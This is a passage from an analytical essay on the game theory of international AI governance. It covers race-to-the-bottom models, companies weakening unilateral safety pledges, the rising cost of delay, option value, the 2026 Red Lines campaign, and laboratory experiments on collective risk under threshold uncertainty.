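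The total falls from 100 to 60. Anna is better off because she loses 40 units of the good but saves the price of 100. With the payoffs Varian used, she gains 49 points and Ben loses 91. She would give the whole 100 herself only if Ben cared so much less than she does that he would pay for fewer than 37 units on his own.

Going first is an advantage in this game because it lets a player commit to doing little. Varian shows that both players would pay for the right to go first, and the one who cares less about the public good would pay more. A government that publicly rules out new restrictions on AI may be trying Anna's tactic, although a public statement is easier to reverse than her decision was.

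*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which people behaved partly as Varian predicted. The experimenters gave 192 students at the University of Nottingham 17 tokens each per round and paired them so that one partner earned more than the other from every token in a shared account. Varian's theory predicts that a pair will contribute 15 tokens if both partners decide at once, and 6 if the partner who earns more from the account goes first. The actual averages were 14.3 and 10.2. First movers seldom gained much by giving nothing, because many of their partners then gave less than was in their own interest to punish them.

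In a second version, one partner valued the account much more than the other. Theory predicted that she would contribute 15 tokens and the other none, whoever went first. When the rules made her go first, subjects did almost exactly that. Gächter and colleagues conclude that people will punish a first mover who free rides but won't reward one who contributes. That is discouraging for a company or government that hopes others will repay its good example. People may at least avoid the worst order of play when they can choose it. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) describes an experiment in which subjects chose when to move and avoided the order in which the keener partner commits to giving little.

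### Models of a race

Emission cuts add up, so one country's effort makes another's less necessary. In a race to build powerful AI, the teams are also trying to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race.

Each team starts with a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team receives 0. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

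Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the other team can win by choosing anything below 0.5. It will, because a nearly 50% chance of winning without a disaster is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, where the other team couldn't win even with no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its advantage divided by the enmity without being undercut. With the same lead and an enmity of one half, it could choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

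The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster if capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity ½ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity ½ | 20% | 44% | 45% |

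More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and in a larger field the winner is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' strength also adds to the danger. A team that doesn't know its own strength is careful, because it might sacrifice safety in a race it would have won anyway. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and two teams that learn they are evenly matched both have a strong reason to cut corners.

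Other countries' reaction worked against Hoel's country, but here the rival's reaction helps a cautious team, at least when there are two teams that don't know their strength. If one team becomes more careful, the other has less to fear from losing to it and can beat it without rushing as much, so it has reason to be more careful too. But the first team has also made itself more likely to lose, and if it does, its precautions will have protected nobody, because only the winner's safety counts.

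In this model the team with the highest score always wins, so every small cut to safety is very valuable when the race is close. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a number, m, that sets how decisive a higher score is. If m is 1, a team whose score is half a point higher wins 62% of the time, and if m is 10, more than 99% of the time. A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then improves a team's chance of winning by more.

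Luck also changes the effect of information. Two countries that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and both cut corners. In one of the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, full information was safer than partial information when m was below about 6, and more dangerous when m was higher. They think races become more decisive near the end, when researchers know which steps remain. A company that publishes its progress might therefore do some good early in a race, but later alarm a rival that is close behind.

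The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use are better illustrations of their argument than tests of it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the US government had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness about capabilities might have prevented the race. But by their figures the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning it was ahead.

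RAND's 2025 model gives an estimate of how much a country loses by holding back alone. With the numbers from the previous section, a country that stays cautious while its rival races can expect 36 points, minus the expected loss from a catastrophe. If it races too, it can expect 60 points, minus the same loss. Holding back alone therefore leaves it 24 points worse off without reducing its expected loss from a catastrophe.

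Abraham and colleagues also count what countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. If the expected loss from a catastrophe is 10 points, a country whose rival is holding back still gains 14 points by racing. Careful development can outweigh that gain if it earns more in the meantime, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. Careful development would have to earn about 1.6 points more per round than racing if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 14 points more if the chance is 50%.

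### Retreats from promises made alone

If acting first puts companies and governments at a disadvantage, we would expect those that have promised to do it to look for ways out, and in 2025 and 2026 several did. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

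Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without some action by regulators.

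Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in the three-month example, the company will use a lead to work on safety if it has one, but it won't promise to fall behind.

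The old pledge was weaker than it looked, since Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Dropping the pledge did not mean that Anthropic would never accept a disadvantage for the sake of caution, as its delay in November showed. But the unconditional promise to pause had also given competitors an assurance that they could gain ground by carrying on, which the new version removes.

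OpenAI had changed its own rules ten months earlier, in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When it announced the new version, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

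Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. They also allow safeguards to erode gradually. If one company lowers its safeguards to a little above those of the most careless developer, a second company can cite the first to justify lowering its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe such a ratchet, in which each team gives up a little safety in response to the others until nobody gains by giving up more. However, the clause could deter some rivals from carelessness, since any advantage they gain from it may not last. OpenAI also undertakes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to keep using the Preparedness Framework, including where the latter's practices go beyond what the law requires.

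The European Union also delayed part of its AI regulation. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive law on AI, and it placed duties on companies in Europe that many competitors elsewhere did not face. The duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were mostly due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The European Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards, which companies needed to comply. Worries about European competitiveness also contributed to the delay, but the late standards would have been a reason to wait even if Europe had no rivals, so the postponement is weaker evidence of a first-mover disadvantage than the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

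### What early movers gain

Many people think this account exaggerates the disadvantages of moving first and leaves out the rewards. An early mover can write the rules that its competitors later have to follow. Anthropic wrote that it wanted the governance of AI risk to be "exportable", and to some extent it succeeded. GovAI reports that AI companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Once a practice becomes law, competitors have to adopt it too, and the first mover is no longer at a disadvantage. It already has the staff and procedures that its competitors now need. It may also have earned the trust of regulators and of customers who can't judge a model's safety for themselves.

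Coming second may also be a smaller disadvantage than it is in the models. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who lags can benefit from the leader's work, and that this benefit could outweigh the gain from being first. They add that a racing country might suffer minor accidents, provoke a public backlash and end up slower than a cautious one.

Brandt offers a more hopeful version of Hoel's game. Hoel's countries know what cuts will cost them. Brandt instead assumes that they start out unsure, that the costs are similar everywhere, and that one country privately learns the costs are low. The others can't verify an announcement, but if that country makes deep cuts, they can infer that the costs are low, and they cut more as well. An AI company that tests a model thoroughly and still releases it on time could similarly show its competitors that such testing need not delay a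 release.

Brandt's model also gives a reason to distrust complaints about cost. In Hoel's setting, a country does less when it expects its neighbours to do more. Each country therefore wants its neighbours to believe its costs are high, so that they expect it to do little and do more themselves. AI companies have the same motive. The executives who say restraint would ruin their position would have to exercise it themselves, and few outsiders can check their estimates.

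These are good reasons to expect the cost to be lower than companies claim, and some precautions may cost nothing. But Brandt warns of what he calls the curse of the initial mover. If several countries are guessing how strongly the others will respond, the one with the highest guess is the most likely to go first, and its guess is also the most likely to be too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

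What happened to Anthropic's policy fits this warning fairly well. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but not to pause. Competitors therefore had to adopt only the part of the policy that was easy to comply with. The pledge to pause, which could have delayed Anthropic by months, didn't become a general rule, and Anthropic gave it up after two and a half years.

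## Why delay costs more as capabilities grow

When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, it was a small company with few customers. By the time it withdrew the promise in 2026, a pause would have cost it far more. As a technology grows more powerful, the case for joint precautions usually gets stronger, but several of the obstacles to them grow too.

### A bigger prize and more players

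In the RAND example of two countries racing to AGI, coming first was worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country gained 24 by accelerating alone. The expected loss from catastrophe was 30, so each country would hold back if it was at least 80% sure the other would too. If talks drag on while AI improves, and coming first becomes worth 200, the gain from accelerating alone rises to 54. The expected loss of 30 is then too small to deter either country, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

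The expected loss probably grows as well, since a more capable system can do more damage. The loss would have to reach about 68 to put the two countries back where they started. Nobody knows whether the prize or the loss grows faster. But governments can see the prize in sales figures and on battlefields, while the loss is an estimate that experts dispute, so the prize is likely to weigh more in their decisions.

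Delay also increases the number of actors who have to agree, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. The table shows this for a capability that costs $100 million today.

| Cost falls each year by a factor of | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | $56 million | $31 million | $9.5 million |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million |
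| 6 | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.08 million |

Only a few dozen organisations might spend $100 million on training a model, but thousands could spend $1.2 million, and a determined individual could spend $80,000.

The middle row is close to the best-known estimate, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the research group Epoch AI. The study compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The uncertainty range is five to fourteen months, or roughly fivefold to 1.8-fold a year. A later Epoch study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used a different method and arrived at higher figures. Cheaper chips further lower the cost of reaching a given performance.

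In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) doubt that these averages apply to everyone. They tested the main improvements on small models and could account for only a small part of the gain. They traced most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs increases with computing power. They conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than most people assumed. If so, an actor with $1 million benefits less than the table suggests, and the number of actors who must agree grows more slowly.

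But a small actor doesn't need to train a model if it can download one. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The two methods differ too much to show that the gap shrank that fast. Another Epoch analysis from 2025 found that within a year of a leading model's release, a model that matches it can run on a single gaming graphics card. Standard tests probably overstate small models' abilities, but even two years is a short time for diplomacy.

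Suppose a ban works only if every party observes it, and each party has a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The ban then has a 77% chance of holding with 5 parties, 36% with 20, and less than 1% with 100.

Biotechnology has followed the same path more slowly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, an average fall of 1.8-fold a year. A hospital can now do work that once needed a national programme. However, sequencing reads DNA rather than writing it, and cheap sequencing does not make anyone a competent virologist.

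The number of actors at the frontier has not grown in this way. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which keeps most competitors out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that greater efficiency lets more actors reach an old level of performance while also letting the richest reach a new level first.

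An agreement to keep the most advanced AI below some dangerous level of capability therefore needs only a few signatories, but they have to sign it before anyone passes that level. After that, governments have to contain a capability that gets cheaper every year, and many more actors matter. Governments get some time to prepare, because the richest developers usually discover a new dangerous capability before others can reproduce it.

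### Harder to check and harder to give up

Cheating also becomes easier to hide as training costs fall. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph it. A $1 million training run can be done on rented machines in a data centre that serves thousands of ordinary customers.

Laws that use computing power as a threshold have the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained at that threshold four years later with about 1.2 × 10²³ calculations. The existing threshold would miss the new model, and lowering it to match would require the regulator to examine training runs eighty times smaller, most of them harmless. But engineers may meanwhile invent better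 ways to inspect chips and data centres, which would make a later agreement easier to police. That is a good reason to fund such work now, whatever one thinks about signing early.

As businesses and armed forces come to depend on a technology, they have more to lose from restricting it. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would deprive an army without them of an option, but it would leave a gap in the defences of an army that had trained its soldiers and made its plans around them. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a conference on such weapons in Geneva that November agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules, but the conference decides by consensus. The physicist Max Tegmark complained that it was the fourteenth year of talk. Activists say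 armies have already used drones that strike without human control in some conflicts, though not yet widely. Humanitarian groups fear that the weapons will soon be too common to regulate easily.

States have sometimes given up weapons they already had. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments launched in September 2025, points out that states destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, most armies had already stopped relying on chemical weapons, so the example is less encouraging for technology that people do rely on, such as drones or AI that runs a company's accounts.

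### Talks that take as long as ever

If a dangerous capability is five years away and a treaty takes four years to negotiate, governments can wait a year before they start. If progress speeds up and the capability is only three years away, they are already a year late, because the treaty still takes four years to negotiate.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of task they can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this "time horizon" was 60 minutes for a Claude model released in February 2025 and 320 minutes for one released that November. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

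The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting year. In METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over a two-year negotiation, a one-hour horizon would grow to 11 hours at the slower rate and to nearly 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, at the faster rate.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are too short, and the best model had reached that limit by the spring of 2026. The 300-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation that nobody can yet check. A long horizon on tidy software tasks also doesn't mean that a model can do seven weeks of an engineer's ordinary work. But even at the slower rate, a new generation of models will arrive before diplomats finish negotiating about the current one. They can reduce this problem by writing rules about what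 a system may do rather than about a particular kind of model.

### Behaving worse before the talks

Countries that expect to negotiate later may do more harm in the meantime than countries that expect no negotiation. The economists Beccherle and Tirole (2011) reached this conclusion in *Regional initiatives and the cost of delaying binding climate change agreements*, after the climate conferences in Kyoto and Copenhagen had left binding commitments to future talks. Free riding already leads countries to pollute too much before a treaty. The prospect of a treaty gives them another reason to pollute, because what a country gets in a bargain depends on how well each side would manage if the talks failed.

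In a simple example of the main effect, two countries will negotiate next year over their AI programmes. If the talks fail, a careful programme will inflict a loss of 10 on the other country and a careless one will inflict a loss of 30. If the talks succeed, neither country inflicts a loss and they share the gain equally, with one compensating the other if necessary.

1. If both are careful, each escapes a loss of 10 and neither owes the other anything.
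2. If only country A is careless, failure would cost A 10 and B 30. Agreement saves them 40 in all, so each should end up 20 better off than if the talks had failed. That puts A at +10 and B at −10, which means that B pays A 10 to stop being careless.
3. If both are careless, each escapes a loss of 30, and again neither pays.

Suppose a careless country also loses 4 from accidents at home. If no talks were expected, each country would be careful and avoid that loss. If talks are expected, a country gains 6 by being careless when the other is careful, and avoids having to pay when the other is careless. So both are careless, their advantages cancel out, and each loses 4, in addition to any harm they do each other before the talks begin.

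Beccherle and Tirole describe two further effects in climate policy. If talks failed, a country with a high-emitting neighbour would have to cut more of its own emissions, so the neighbour could do less. Those extra cuts would also be increasingly expensive, which makes the cleaner country more eager to reach a deal.

A government preparing for talks on AI might similarly build more data centres than it needs, or keep export restrictions it would otherwise drop, to have something to concede. There is little direct evidence that any government has done this, and all of them have other reasons to build data centres. Negotiators can weaken the incentive by measuring everyone's concessions from a past date. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, for example, measured most countries' cuts against their 1990 emissions. But a past baseline does not change what each side could do if the talks collapsed, so part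 of the incentive remains.

### When waiting is sensible

Someone who waits may also learn something useful before deciding. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value, and study it as **real options**. Option value is highest when good information is coming soon and the decision would be hard to reverse.

Suppose a rule costs 40 to introduce, and there is an even chance that the danger it guards against is real. The rule is worth 100 if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so introducing it today is worth 50 − 40, or 10, on average. If a year of research would settle the question, a government could wait and pay the 40 only if the danger proved real. Waiting is then better, because it is worth half of 100 − 40, or 30, on average.

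This calculation leaves out the harm done during the year of delay. If the danger is real and a year's delay destroys 20 of the rule's 100 points of benefit, waiting is worth 20 points, which is still more than acting now. If delay destroys 50, waiting is worth only 5. The two choices are equal when delay destroys 40. The growing prize, the spread of cheap models and the other factors all increase the benefit lost to delay, so a government that was right to wait one year may be wrong to do so again the next.

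The answer also depends on whether the government can undo the rule. If it could recover 30 of the 40 after learning that the danger was imaginary, acting today would be worth 25, and waiting would be better only if delay destroyed less than 10. Waiting is a loss if the government would learn nothing from the year's research.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 2000) describes two opposing effects on when to act. Money spent complying with a rule often can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but environmental damage is often permanent, which favours acting early. People who invoke option value tend to mention only the effect that supports their position.

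David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change a technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time it knows the effects, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised societies to favour choices that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

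Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology speeds up growth but might be able to cause a disaster, and society learns over time whether it can. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, the best policy is to adopt the technology more slowly the faster its productivity grows.

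The option-value model supports delaying the use of the technology. People who want to postpone regulation often borrow the argument, but postponing a rule usually means that companies keep adopting AI and armies keep deploying it, which can be harder to reverse than the rule would have been. A legislature can quickly repeal a duty to report accidents, or give a testing requirement an expiry date, but it can't recall a published model. Option value is therefore a sound argument against a permanent, burdensome treaty based on guesses about AI in 2035, but a poor one against measures that are easy to drop.

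### Waiting for evidence or waiting for others

A government or company that is waiting for its rivals may say it is waiting for evidence, because that sounds more responsible. Outsiders can often tell which it is doing by checking whether it has said in advance what evidence would change its mind and what it would then do. Anthropic's original policy specified both, but the 2026 version makes a pause depend on the company's lead, so the company is now openly waiting for others.

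Another test is whether the actor would accept if all its rivals offered to join tomorrow and no new evidence arrived. If it would, it was waiting for them. An actor that really doubted the danger would decline or ask for a trial period.

A government or company that wants more evidence should help produce it by paying for tests, admitting outside evaluators or requiring companies to report accidents. When the evidence comes, it should act rather than ask for more. If it postpones action, a new date and a stated reason are good signs. The European Union gave both when it postponed its rules on high-risk AI. By contrast, the US government simply missed its August 2025 deadline for revising its policy on screening DNA orders.

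These tests can mislead, because a government may keep its threshold secret for fear that a rival would stop just short of it. Other governments aren't waiting for anything. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump as telling the assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objects to international control itself, so neither more evidence nor a promise from Beijing would answer his objection.

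### The Red Lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to have an international agreement on AI "red lines" in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that every country would forbid, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The call's signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

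They justified the date by arguing, as above, that waiting would leave less technical and political room for effective action while harm across borders became more likely. But the plan they proposed was slower than what they demanded. Even if it had succeeded, 2026 would have ended with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by a group of willing countries starting them, and a binding treaty would have come later.

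By mid-2026 the organisers had reported six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no new red line adopted by governments. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later the leaders of more than twenty countries asked for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*).

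France instead produced its own declaration on 9 November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten AI companies among the first signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and prohibits nothing specific, and the French Center for AI Safety, one of the two groups that run the Red Lines campaign, said it lacked teeth. It is still the closest thing so far to the group of willing countries that the campaign had hoped for.

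Delay has not made every part of the task harder, because more governments want rules for AI as it becomes more powerful. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Within two weeks of the Paris meeting, President Macron claimed the signatures of 18 heads of state and government. But most of the governments that want rules have no frontier AI company and would give up little by agreeing, while the two countries that matter most have the most to lose.

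On 23 November, five weeks before the Red Lines deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted it ready within a year. The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. Even if governments meet Guterres's date, which would be much faster than the talks on autonomous weapons, they will be nearly eleven months late. During that delay, METR's time horizon would almost triple at the slower of its two growth rates and grow about thirteenfold at the faster.

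## Uncertain thresholds and warning events

The Red Lines campaign asked governments to act before an accident forced them to. Many people who work on AI policy expect a frightening but limited accident to come first and persuade governments to cooperate. Economists have tested parts of this idea in the laboratory, and past accidents provide rougher evidence.

### Groups that must pay to avoid a loss

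In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each student in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they risked losing all of it, and they knew the odds from the start.

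A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a group that reached the target took home €20. If nobody paid, each would take home an average of €4 when the chance of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. None of the ten groups reached the target at 10%. Only one of ten did at 50%, which is unsurprising because paying was no better on average than gambling. At 90%, five of ten groups failed, even though everyone could see that students would take home five times as much if they all paid their fair share than if nobody paid.

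Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality and promises to the game. They kept the groups of six, the €40 and the €120 target, and set the chance of loss at 50%. A computer made everyone's first three choices, which put €36 into each group's account. In half the groups, it took €6 from each player. In the others, it took €12 from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones. Players in some groups could also make non-binding announcements, twice during the game, of how much they meant to give.

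Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target and only two of ten unequal groups did. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal groups succeeded. With so few groups, chance could explain some of these differences, but players largely kept their word.

Successful groups also paid more early on. In the first round that players controlled, members of successful groups gave an average of €1.92, compared with €1.25 in failing groups. Rich players in unequal groups gave an average of €3.17 when their group succeeded and €2.06 when it failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. But successful groups may simply have contained more generous people, who would have given more in every round whatever the others did. Still, a first mover has better prospects here than in the Nottingham experiment, where partners did not reward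 a first mover for contributing. When a group needs a fixed total, an early payment reduces the amount still needed and makes the next person's payment more worthwhile.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Those students knew exactly how much they needed. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must become before its makers lose control of it.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten students buy poker chips for a common pool. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member. If the pool fell short of 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither binding. Some groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200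 chips, and a spinning wheel picked the number after everyone had paid. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tried narrower ranges for the threshold. The table combines the two papers, with ten groups in each row.

| Chips needed | Loss to each member if the group fell short | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
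|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt the groups' results, but every group failed when the threshold was uncertain by a range of 20 chips. Suppose a group needs exactly 150 chips and will reach that number only if every student contributes as planned. A student who withholds one €1 chip saves €0.95, because contributing it would have returned €0.05, but then loses €15. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the expected loss is still €15, so the student should still contribute. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, contributing one chip lowers the chance of disaster by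 only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student, so the student does better by keeping the €0.95.

Doubt about the threshold has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the chip is bad for the group, because contributing it would have cost €1 and given each of the ten members €0.15 in safety and €0.05 in cash, or €2 across the group.

The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could fall anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip is worth €15/w to its buyer, which exceeds €0.95 only when w is less than about 15.8. Groups facing a range of 10 chips often succeeded, and groups facing a range of 20 never did.

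Students were also less honest in their pledges when they were unsure of the threshold. Those given the widest range of possible thresholds pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, 15.8 chips each compared with 14.7, and then gave about half of what they had promised. Students who knew the threshold used their pledges to coordinate, while the others mostly used theirs to get somebody else to contribute. Pledges are therefore most reliable among people who already want to do their part if the others do.

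A warning could help by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with groups of six at an Australian university. Each player had $40 to keep or contribute over ten rounds, and would lose 90% of whatever they had left if the group fell short of a target. When groups knew that the target was $120, nine of ten reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three of ten contributed $120. Other groups began with the same wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. Four of ten groups contributed $120 when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and seven of ten did when it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132.

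The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. A vaguer warning had almost no effect. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warnings may also be false or come too late to use.

### From students to states

Tavoni and colleagues caution against reading too much into their results, since cutting emissions is far more complex than reaching a known total. But Manfred Milinski thinks the game captures the basic interaction at a climate summit and that dismissing it could be a huge mistake, according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences*.

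The experiment's incentives probably apply to governments and AI companies better than its percentages do. The students were anonymous, risked a few euros they had been given and answered to no voters or shareholders. Governments know each other, bargain for years and can punish cheating, which should help them cooperate. But the students could gain only the money they saved, while an AI company that presses on may also win the market. The students also knew the range in which the threshold lay, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a threshold exists.

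Higher stakes, however, could make cooperation worthwhile despite more uncertainty. If the loss had been €150, groups could have tolerated a range of up to 158 chips instead of 15.8, and students facing a range of 100 to 200 would have had good reason to buy. A government that expected to lose everything would restrain itself despite a great deal of doubt about where the danger begins. The experiments are therefore most discouraging about actors who think the loss would be serious but bearable, or who think their own restraint would barely change the odds.

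Negotiators can also set their own limit, as governments did in 2009 when they agreed to limit warming to two degrees. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the emissions cuts those governments then pledged were too small to meet it. Crossing a negotiated limit does not in itself trigger a catastrophe, so governments have to impose the penalty themselves.

### What past accidents led to

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. On 26 September governments adopted two binding conventions, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours and one covering emergency assistance. They could act quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had members on both sides of the Cold War, had published guidelines on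 both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

The conventions also required little. States had to warn their neighbours, but they did not have to close any reactors. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

Other accidents led to less international action. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did no real harm abroad and led to American reforms but no treaty. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and led to a nonbinding action plan.

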